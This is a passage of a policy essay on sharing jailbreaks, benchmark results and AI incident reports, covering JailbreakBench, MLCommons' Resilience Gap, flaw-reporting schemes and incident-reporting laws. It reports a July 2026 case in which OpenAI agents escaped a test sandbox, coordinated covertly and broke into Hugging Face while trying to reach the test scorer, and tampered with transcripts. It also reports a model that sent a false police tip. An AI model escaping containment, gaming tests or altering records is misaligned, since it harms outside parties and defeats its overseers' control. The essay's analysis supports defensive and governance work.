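The Forum could answer much of this criticism without opening the exchange. An independent auditor, bound by a confidentiality agreement, could count the records, measure how long the companies took to fix the flaws and check that their conversations kept to the permitted uses. The auditor would add little to the risk of a leak, because staff at six companies can already see the material.

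## Jailbreak collections and evaluation results: from open files to withheld attacks

The Frontier Model Forum's members share their jailbreaks only with one another. Academic researchers have usually posted theirs online so that others can check whether the attacks work as well as claimed. Many of these attacks end up in benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. Some benchmark builders have started to withhold their attacks, partly because they fear misuse.

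### Attack files anyone can download

JailbreakBench, which Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines a fixed list of harmful requests, a shared method for judging models' answers and an open archive of attacks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that its designers made publishing the attack files a condition of submission. The purpose is to let other teams repeat an experiment and see whether they get the same result. Genome funders attached a similar condition to their grants.

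In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,803 stored responses from four models in the archive. Of these, 940 (52 per cent) are labelled as successful jailbreaks, and some contain complete phishing instructions or defamatory articles. Anyone can download the files in plain text, under a licence that permits almost any use, without applying for access or seeing a warning.

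Chu and colleagues say that repositories like this "effectively function as open-source attack resources". That seems too strong for the stored responses. The newest of the four models is GPT-4, and a criminal who wants a phishing email in 2026 has easier ways to get one. The attacks are more reusable than the responses they produced, but the audit did not test whether they still work on current models. As a remedy, Chu and colleagues ask benchmark builders to add prominent warnings and guidelines on responsible use, which might make an honest user more careful but would not stop anyone else.

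The wider audit covered 31 safety benchmarks from the two years after ChatGPT's launch and found that only 6 per cent had ethical guidance in their code repositories. This figure makes the field look more careless than it is, because 13 of the 31 test whether models make up facts, and their files presumably contain little that an attacker could use.

### Eight models and 264 harmful requests

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds standard tests for AI, took a more restrictive approach. Its jailbreak benchmark measures how much less safe a model becomes when someone tries to get past its safeguards.

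The team began with about 12,000 public prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons's existing safety benchmark, and ran them on 12 models. It kept the prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely, since a prompt that never produces a harmful answer is useless as a test. It preferred those that most models had handled safely, because a jailbreak can only defeat a safeguard that works. Two reviewers then chose 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards, which include violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and invasion of privacy.

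The team sent the resulting 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then altered with known jailbreaks. Language models used as judges classed 11.08 per cent of the answers to the original requests as unsafe, and 18.65 per cent of the answers to the altered ones. MLCommons calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap.

The gap varied a lot between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those three may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the altered requests. The judges may also have misread some of the answers. Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell which explanation is right.

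Results for individual hazards show why testing only with plain requests is not enough. Models gave unsafe answers to plain requests about violent crime only 1.56 per cent of the time, but this rose to 16.67 per cent under attack. For indiscriminate weapons, the rate rose from 3.65 to 17.85 per cent.

All these percentages depend on judges that make many mistakes. Compared with human labels, they passed 16.4 per cent of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers as unsafe. At those error rates, they would flag at least 37.9 per cent of a model's answers even if every answer were safe, but they flagged only 11.08 and 18.65 per cent in these results. They must therefore have flagged safe answers much less often in the benchmark than in the human-labelled sample. Nobody can work out how much less often without seeing the answers, which MLCommons withholds.

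### What MLCommons publishes and what it withholds

| | Public | For authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, the altered requests and the code |
| Judging | Stages, scoring rules and error rates | The judge models, their instructions and their thresholds |
| Results for each model | Overall grade and Resilience Gap | Results by hazard and by type of attack; individual answers |
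| Results for all models combined | Results by hazard and by type of attack | Human labels and scoring records |

MLCommons restricts the full evidence to "authorized auditors and researchers under controlled conditions". Maple and colleagues do not explain how a researcher would apply, who would decide or how long it would take. They mention only one outside review, of the attack code, by one of MLCommons's own member organisations. IBBIS, by comparison, has a committee for such requests and tells rejected applicants why they were turned down.

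The team treated every decision to publish as irreversible because nobody can recall published results and developers cannot repair downloaded copies of the eight models, which are all open-weight. For each hazard, the team therefore considered the worst realistic harm from a release rather than the typical harm. It asked how severe and widespread that harm might be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether attackers lacked information or materials.

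Applied strictly, this reasoning would justify publishing nothing, since almost any result might help somebody, but MLCommons reached different decisions for different hazards. Indiscriminate weapons could cause a catastrophe, and specialised knowledge is one of the main things that would-be attackers lack, so MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed on this hazard than an average across all the models. Averages can reveal individual records, as Homer's test showed for DNA, but an attacker can't learn from an average across eight models which one to try.

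The team expected to be equally cautious with results on child sexual exploitation, because the content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts told it that organisations fighting this abuse would benefit from knowing how each model performed. MLCommons now plans to publish those results once it can attach a margin of error, a condition that a member organisation suggested. It cannot attach one yet, because the judges are too unreliable and 24 requests per hazard is a small sample.

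MLCommons withholds each model's results for every other hazard because of the same lack of precision. Most of the missing figures are too inaccurate to publish, but a reader who isn't told why they are missing might assume they are dangerous. A steward should state the reason for withholding results, because inaccurate results can be improved and then released.

### Why public tests wear out

MLCommons would have a reason to withhold its attacks even if they were harmless. If a test is public, developers can train their models on it, deliberately or by collecting it along with the rest of the web. This is called contamination. A model that had learned to refuse the exact wording of all 264 requests would get a perfect score but might still comply with another harmful request. Developers who know how a particular judge works can also tune a model to score well with it, so MLCommons keeps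 its judges' instructions private.

A test question loses value once the developers being tested have seen it. This problem has no real counterpart in genomics, because a DNA sequence stays accurate however many people read it. Maple and colleagues report that BenchRisk, a 2025 study led by Sean McGregor, found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity.

MLCommons's own test may be contaminated, because its 264 requests came from AILuminate's public practice set and developers could have trained on them beforehand. If they did, their models would have refused more of the plain requests, which would probably make the gap between plain requests and attacks look wider than it is. MLCommons plans to take requests from AILuminate's private set in later versions.

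The need to keep the prompts secret also limited which models the team could test. Testing a closed model usually means sending the prompts to its developer, so the team chose open-weight models partly to control who kept copies. Closed models' terms of service may also forbid this kind of testing. The first results therefore exclude closed commercial models such as Claude.

Developers have good reason to train on jailbreaks, because a model that has learned to resist them is safer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some methods let developers block a whole class of attacks after seeing only a few examples. But how well a model resists attacks it has trained on is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. AILuminate therefore gives developers about half of its prompts for practice and keeps the rest for the official test. Other benchmark builders restrict access to their datasets and replace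 them periodically, or generate new attacks for each round.

### Results of biological tests

An evaluation result can be sensitive even if it contains no attack. If a developer announces that its model is unusually good at solving virology problems and has weak safeguards, anyone who wants to misuse that ability knows which model to try. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed three tiers for reporting on such tests.

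| Tier | Who sees the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as other developers, government agencies and selected researchers | Detailed methods and analysis; full accounts of how someone might cause harm |
| 3 | People who need the information to act, such as the model's developer | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

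The tier can change with the result. Developers would normally name the models they tested, for example, but not if the test revealed a weakness that could greatly increase the danger. Some experts told the Forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If a model has such an ability, its developer might publish only the overall level of risk.

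Each of these choices is sensible, but together they would give the public much more detail about reassuring results than about alarming ones. Readers might also learn to treat a sudden lack of detail as a warning, and withholding details would then conceal less than the developer intended. An outside body that saw every result could at least confirm that the public summaries were fair.

The Forum suggests that developers may share vulnerabilities more widely after fixing them, or after a set time such as 12 months, but does not require them to.

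The third tier also seems to conflict with the Forum's own exchange. The Forum says tier 3 material should not circulate even within trusted networks, which include other developers. Ten days later it announced the agreement under which its members share vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. The two policies are compatible if a company counts as needing to know when its own model may have the same weakness. For jailbreaks that work on many models, most developers would qualify.

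The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI exchanged results in July 2026. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 included results from the institute, which had found universal jailbreaks within hours. These jailbreaks work for a wide range of harmful requests. Readers of the report could learn that such attacks existed without getting a copy of one.

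Later that month, FAR.AI, the non-profit testing group that Gleave leads, reported the opposite result. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that several hundred thousand automated prompts, spread over four models, produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version. Both results could be right, since the institute's specialists may have found attacks that FAR.AI's software could not, or OpenAI may have fixed the flaws between the two tests. The public cannot tell which explanation is correct, but an analyst with both sets of records probably could.

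The severity scale that Anthropic began developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google would help here. Quartz (2026) reported that it scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover.

### Sending one report to several developers

An outside researcher who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell and when to publish. The established practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the affected developers first and publishes after they have had time to fix the flaw. The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed adapting this practice to AI.

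Longpre and Appel summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would complete a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. They would also state how often the bad output appears, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. A new coordination centre would send the report to every organisation that might need to act. Developers would publish rules for testing their systems and promise not to sue researchers who followed them.

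FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, puts much of this plan into a website:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the answer to the last question is yes, the site refers the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, since even possessing it may be a crime.
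2. The site shows only the questions that are relevant to the case. Six are compulsory, and a detailed report may have up to 30.
3. The site suggests recipients based on the system and the flaw, and the reporter decides which of them should get the report.
4. The site produces the report in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The reporter can also download it and send it privately.

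One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the AI field to copy. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there review the report and, if it warrants action, contact the other developers and the companies that build products on the affected model. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalogue that security teams use to track vulnerabilities.

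FLARE-AI delivers reports without storing them centrally, so a thief cannot steal the whole collection from it. It also doesn't pool the reports, so an analyst who wanted to know how often a certain flaw occurred would have to ask the organisations that received them.

There is little evidence yet of how well it works. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describe it as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed problems such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. These sessions show that people can use the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether it leads more people to report flaws or developers to respond faster.

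FLARE-AI also leaves the length of the repair period to the researcher and the recipients. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that embargoes in cybersecurity traditionally lasted a few months, and that researchers could tell other affected parties privately in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic set stricter terms when they pay for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, requiring participants to sign non-disclosure agreements with no fixed end. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether a participant can warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

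Secrecy is easy to justify before a flaw is repaired, especially for weapons, but a permanent ban on mentioning the flaw after the repair is much harder to justify. Anthropic has set different terms in a separate programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

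Many developers have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their vulnerability programmes, and Google argues that fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better terms, but the programmes' rules support most of their complaints.

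Legal protection is incomplete too. A developer's terms of service may forbid the probing that reveals a flaw, so researchers need a safe harbour. In July 2026, security agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published guidance for companies on running disclosure programmes, with suggested safe-harbour wording, according to the following week's *Policy Pulse* (2026). The guidance may not help people who find jailbreaks, because a safe harbour for security research may not cover flaws that the company's security programme excludes.

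### What withholding prevents and what it costs

Nobody appears to have measured whether withholding jailbreaks reduces misuse. The most relevant evidence is FAR.AI's leaderboard, which estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every field tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost at more than $14,000.

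Some of the successful attacks used parts from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about 15 minutes. Published attacks can therefore help an attacker, which supports withholding new ones. But so much is already public that keeping one more benchmark's files private would do little to hinder an attacker. FAR.AI also ran the same attacks on all four models, and two of the models resisted them. A developer's own defences seem to matter more than whether a particular attack is public.

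Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite accounts of Boko Haram training its members to get past AI safeguards and of Russian criminals using jailbreaks for cyberattacks. These accounts show that the danger is real, but they don't show that the attackers learned anything from a researcher's archive.

The harm to reproducibility is better documented. When Maple and colleagues tested published attacks for the MLCommons benchmark, some succeeded less often than the original papers had reported. Researchers had defined success differently, and newer models sometimes resisted old attacks. The team could discover this only because the earlier researchers had described their attacks publicly. Outsiders can't check the MLCommons results in the same way.

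An error in the benchmark shows why such checks are useful. After the test, Maple and colleagues noticed that one attack had used a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to write its prompts, although the same model was among the eight tested. This may have made Qwen look worse than it should. They disclosed the problem and calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade. An outsider could hardly have found the mistake, because the identity of the attack is secret.

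Open files do not guarantee reproducibility. Chu and colleagues could run the code of only 39 per cent of the benchmarks without modifying it. Their two testers fixed the same faults in different ways, so two teams using the same benchmark may not run quite the same test. Still, broken code is more useful than none, because a team can repair it instead of taking the published result on trust.

Small research groups probably lose the most, although nobody seems to have counted how many projects they abandoned or never started. Chu and colleagues say that benchmark code is used mainly by early-career researchers, who may not know anyone at MLCommons or a leading developer. They can practise on JailbreakBench's archive, but a defence that stops attacks on GPT-4 may fail against those that work on current models. Chu and colleagues also found that papers with working code attracted more citations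 than papers without accessible code. Perhaps openness encourages further research, or perhaps better-known scientists are more likely to publish working code. Heidi Williams separated these kinds of explanations in her study of Celera's genes, but nobody appears to have done so for jailbreaks.

On this evidence, keeping tests valid is a stronger reason for withholding most jailbreaks than preventing misuse. Attacks that would help someone build a weapon are an exception, because a single success could be catastrophic. Once a benchmark is retired, its test no longer needs to stay valid, so MLCommons could release the less dangerous attacks that current models resist. Until then, it could give a university team with no stake in the benchmark full access to repeat the test and publish whether the scores can be reproduced.

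## Incident reports after the 2026 Hugging Face breach

Unlike a jailbreak report, which describes what someone could make a model do, an incident report describes what a model has already done, often to people outside the company that built it. It may be less useful to an attacker, but it is more useful to someone bringing a lawsuit. In the best-documented incident so far, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment during tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

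### Eight weeks of warnings

The models were running as agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The technical report by OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the open internet | An internal OpenAI team saw instances of this at about the same time |
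| 27 June | Monitoring software flagged unusual activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software store | Responders shut the store down, but the leaders of incident response did not realise that agents were exchanging messages through it |
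| 6–7 July | OpenAI reported a flaw in the store to its developer, JFrog, and resumed testing | OpenAI and JFrog |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI did not yet suspect its own models |
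| 19 July | After another alert, OpenAI began stopping the tests | Responders, who saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were involved | The public |

OpenAI discovered the breach four days after Hugging Face announced it, and nearly eight weeks after its own staff had seen agents reach the internet. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

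OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection within a day of comparing records. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had collected, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents stored their files. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI did not make the connection until this exchange.

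The shared records are stronger evidence for pooling than Anthropic's later search of its own logs, because they explained an attack while both companies were still investigating it. However, an exchange limited to leading developers would not have connected the two companies, since Hugging Face does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. A broader pool would have helped earlier only if somebody had contributed the observations from May and June, which the people who made them did not treat as an emergency.

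### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

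Investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, although The Decoder had described the goal as stealing the answers. Many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete, and were looking for another way to get a passing score.

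Other developers can use that finding immediately by checking their tests for impossible tasks. They can also check what their training rewards, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. Developers can make both checks without knowing how the agents broke in.

The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another breach. The public therefore has little information about the decision to let the test continue on 27 June except OpenAI's account. METR did not see that account before publication and did not check it.

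OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

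METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. The staff say this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

The evidence was also imperfect. OpenAI supplied fuller records for the third visit, after METR pointed out gaps in what it had received. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools to analyse it, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. The agents had also tampered with about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. A steward that collects incident reports should therefore ask how the company recorded its evidence and whether the models could have changed it.

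### Which laws required a report

According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. Three states and the European Union have passed their own rules:

| Law | In force | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
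| New York, RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

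- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

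The Hugging Face breach comes closest to the last of these, because the agents tampered with records of their own actions during a test of something else. But the law reserves "catastrophic" for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. That reading of the law is defensible, but it means that hundreds of agents can break into another company without their developer having to tell the state. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the law's definition of "catastrophic", which New York and Illinois essentially share.

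Shorter deadlines would make little difference while the reporting threshold stays so high. OpenAI went public a day after it connected its models to the breach, well within any of these limits. A report would have been more useful after the alert on 27 June. If that alert had met the threshold, California's 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the agents broke in. Someone at OpenAI would have had to write the report and might have connected the alert with what colleagues had seen in May, even if sending it to an official might not have prevented the attack.

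A deadline that starts at discovery also does not address slow detection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before any legal deadline would have started to run.

Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services. They are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without names. This protects the companies and gives the public some idea of the total, but engineers at other developers could learn little from that total about preventing the next breach. New York's law sets up an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules.

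### The European inquiry

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models. The office judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. The breach arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

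Another difficulty is that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI kept this one for internal research. A rule limited to released products would miss many of the incidents that matter most, because developers test their most capable systems internally first.

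Even a successful inquiry might not help other developers. GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn across the industry.

The laws also leave out many smaller actors. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York for deciding whom to regulate based on how much computing power and money went into training. An agent can be dangerous because of the tools and freedom its user gives it, even if its model was cheap to train. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer may never hear of an incident. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the companies that supply and deploy AI systems as well as those that train them.

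### A broader American definition

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a much broader definition of an incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The guidance uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI.

An "SI control incident" occurs when agents, without being instructed to, take significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one.

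In OpenAI's timeline, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, which would probably be a near miss under these definitions. Agents succeeded on 26 May, which would already have been a control incident, more than six weeks before the breach.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker instructs an agent to take, so an incident caused primarily by a jailbreak does not count as a control incident. This separates two problems that need different fixes, but a pool that accepted only control incidents would miss a good deal of harm. The agencies also describe the term inconsistently. The NSA (2026) press release refers to actions "with real-world impacts", whereas the guidance includes events that affect no outside party. A company that read only the press release might leave out most of its internal incidents.

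The ten practices run from preparation to reporting. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance also recommends that companies set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. Hoefer adds that the guidance creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies, and that it recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and write a review afterwards.

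The agencies' plans for using the reports are less developed. The guidance leaves a common severity score to future work. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report on the May workshop, also listed incident information sharing as an area for future work. Companies can therefore send reports to the federal government before it has settled how other developers will learn from them.

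### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force is building a separate reporting system. In early October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Its first formal meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology.

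Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to design the system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports the leaders' warning that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so it is uncertain what would happen to a company that reported late. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the task force has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe three bills in Congress that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI without overriding stronger state laws.

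Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's website, says the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Even if agencies agree, they can only promise to limit their own enforcement. A company could still face lawsuits from victims and action by the states.

Developers are setting their own deadlines. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, the oldest from the previous October, and announced a voluntary disclosure procedure. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually involving other companies, will take longer. Any employee may propose a case and can appeal to senior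 leaders if overruled.

This is an improvement on an 11-month delay. But the company decides which category a case belongs in, and the Hugging Face breach would probably have fallen into the slowest one. Outsiders affected by an incident need to hear about it most urgently, yet only their cases have no fixed deadline. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised for waiting until it had finished its investigation.

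### What public databases can see

McGregor's public AI Incident Database contains more than a thousand incidents, and its editors work mainly from news stories and other public reports. The OECD's public monitor uses software to find and group news articles about AI incidents. The software can cover far more articles than human editors can, but it is more likely to be wrong about what happened.

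Both collections depend on somebody making an incident public. The agents' activity in May and June was visible only inside OpenAI at the time, so neither could have included it when a warning would have been useful. In another case, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

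Nobody knows how many incidents are missing from the public record. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. If they are right, the publicly known cases are a small fraction, and an unrepresentative one, because journalists are more likely to write about a famous company or a false murder tip than about an agent that quietly exceeded its permissions.

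A rise in the number of entries could therefore mean that AI systems are failing more often, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become more interested. A company that discloses its failures may also look worse than one that hides them. Incidents are hard to count even with full information. One of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September involved 27 separate summaries in which a model had left itself improper instructions, and a database could reasonably record these as one incident or 27.

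Public collections can still show that a kind of failure exists and help check whether companies have told regulators about events the press has already covered. Finding out how often near misses happen requires collecting reports from the companies.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants governments to change what companies must report and what happens afterwards. Each of its recommendations addresses a weakness that the Hugging Face breach exposed:

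| Recommendation | The problem in this case |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI had warnings weeks before the breach |
| Include training, testing and internal use | An unreleased research model did most of the damage |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI chose the investigators, set the scope and could redact the report |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew its agents were involved |
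| Specify which data companies must keep | Some activity was missing from METR's data, and agents had altered some transcripts |
| Test safe-harbour arrangements for early, candid reports | OpenAI's admissions about May and June could become evidence against it |
| Require repairs, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI published a plan, but no US reporting law made it do so |

The proposal for independent investigation has the clearest support, since METR learned a great deal in six days but could not examine some of the most important decisions. But governments would need enough qualified investigators. CyberScoop reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of organisations such as METR and Redwood. A legal requirement could worsen this reliance at first by increasing demand for the same few people.

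### Whether near misses should be compulsory

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt. One odd event is easy to dismiss, but a collection of reports can show which controls keep failing and which ones catch the failures. Hoefer thinks it could also help officials distinguish a new kind of failure from an ordinary security problem. Voluntary reporting is unlikely to produce a complete collection, because the companies with the most embarrassing records have the most reason to keep them private.

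The Frontier Model Forum's objection that near misses belong in voluntary channels deserves weight, even though it comes from an industry body. A company discovers near misses by looking for them. If it is legally required to report each one, a company with good monitoring will have more paperwork and a worse public record than a careless competitor, and may decide to look less closely.

The volume of reports is also a practical problem. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the breach. If every attempt to get around a restriction required a separate report, officials would receive more than they could read and might miss the next serious warning.

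The wording would also need work, because "reasonably foreseeable" is open to much the same criticism as "reasonably anticipated" in American rules on dangerous biological research. A law could instead list a few events that a company can recognise without predicting what might follow, such as an agent reaching the internet when it should have had no access, or taking administrator control of a system outside its task. Companies could report those events individually and give regular totals for less serious attempts. That would have covered OpenAI's warnings of 26 May and 5 July without requiring a separate report on every failed attempt.

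### Safe harbour for companies that report

OpenAI says in its report that a team saw agents on the internet in May and that staff let the June test continue. Such disclosures show why lawyers worry about candid accounts. Hoefer observes that these facts could help a regulator or prosecutor as well as a plaintiff. A safe harbour would give a company some legal protection in return for reporting such facts promptly.

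Companies already appear to plan around this risk. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and retained experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist them. Companies often organise investigations this way because courts may treat work done for lawyers as confidential. OpenAI still published a detailed account, but a company that followed McGregor's advice more strictly might publish nothing.

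OpenAI's candour in this case is weak evidence that safe harbour is unnecessary. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and contacted the FBI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet. We can infer little from the case about what a company would do if it were the only one that knew. OpenAI's disclosure of six further incidents in September is better evidence that companies will sometimes volunteer such information, though by then the company was under unusual scrutiny.

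The more serious objection is that if reporting protected a developer from every claim, a company in Hugging Face's position would have to pay for damage that someone else's agents had caused. Developers would also have less reason to prevent incidents. Matias and Zhang would make reporting less burdensome and require strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest, which would encourage honest reports without cancelling anyone's right to compensation.

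Under a narrower safe harbour, no one could use a company's report in court to prove the company was at fault, but victims could still sue over its conduct and obtain the original logs and emails. Regulators could reduce penalties for a company that reported on time and fixed the problem, and withdraw the reduction if the company had concealed anything. The NIH gave no such credit to the dbGaP user who reported their own violation.

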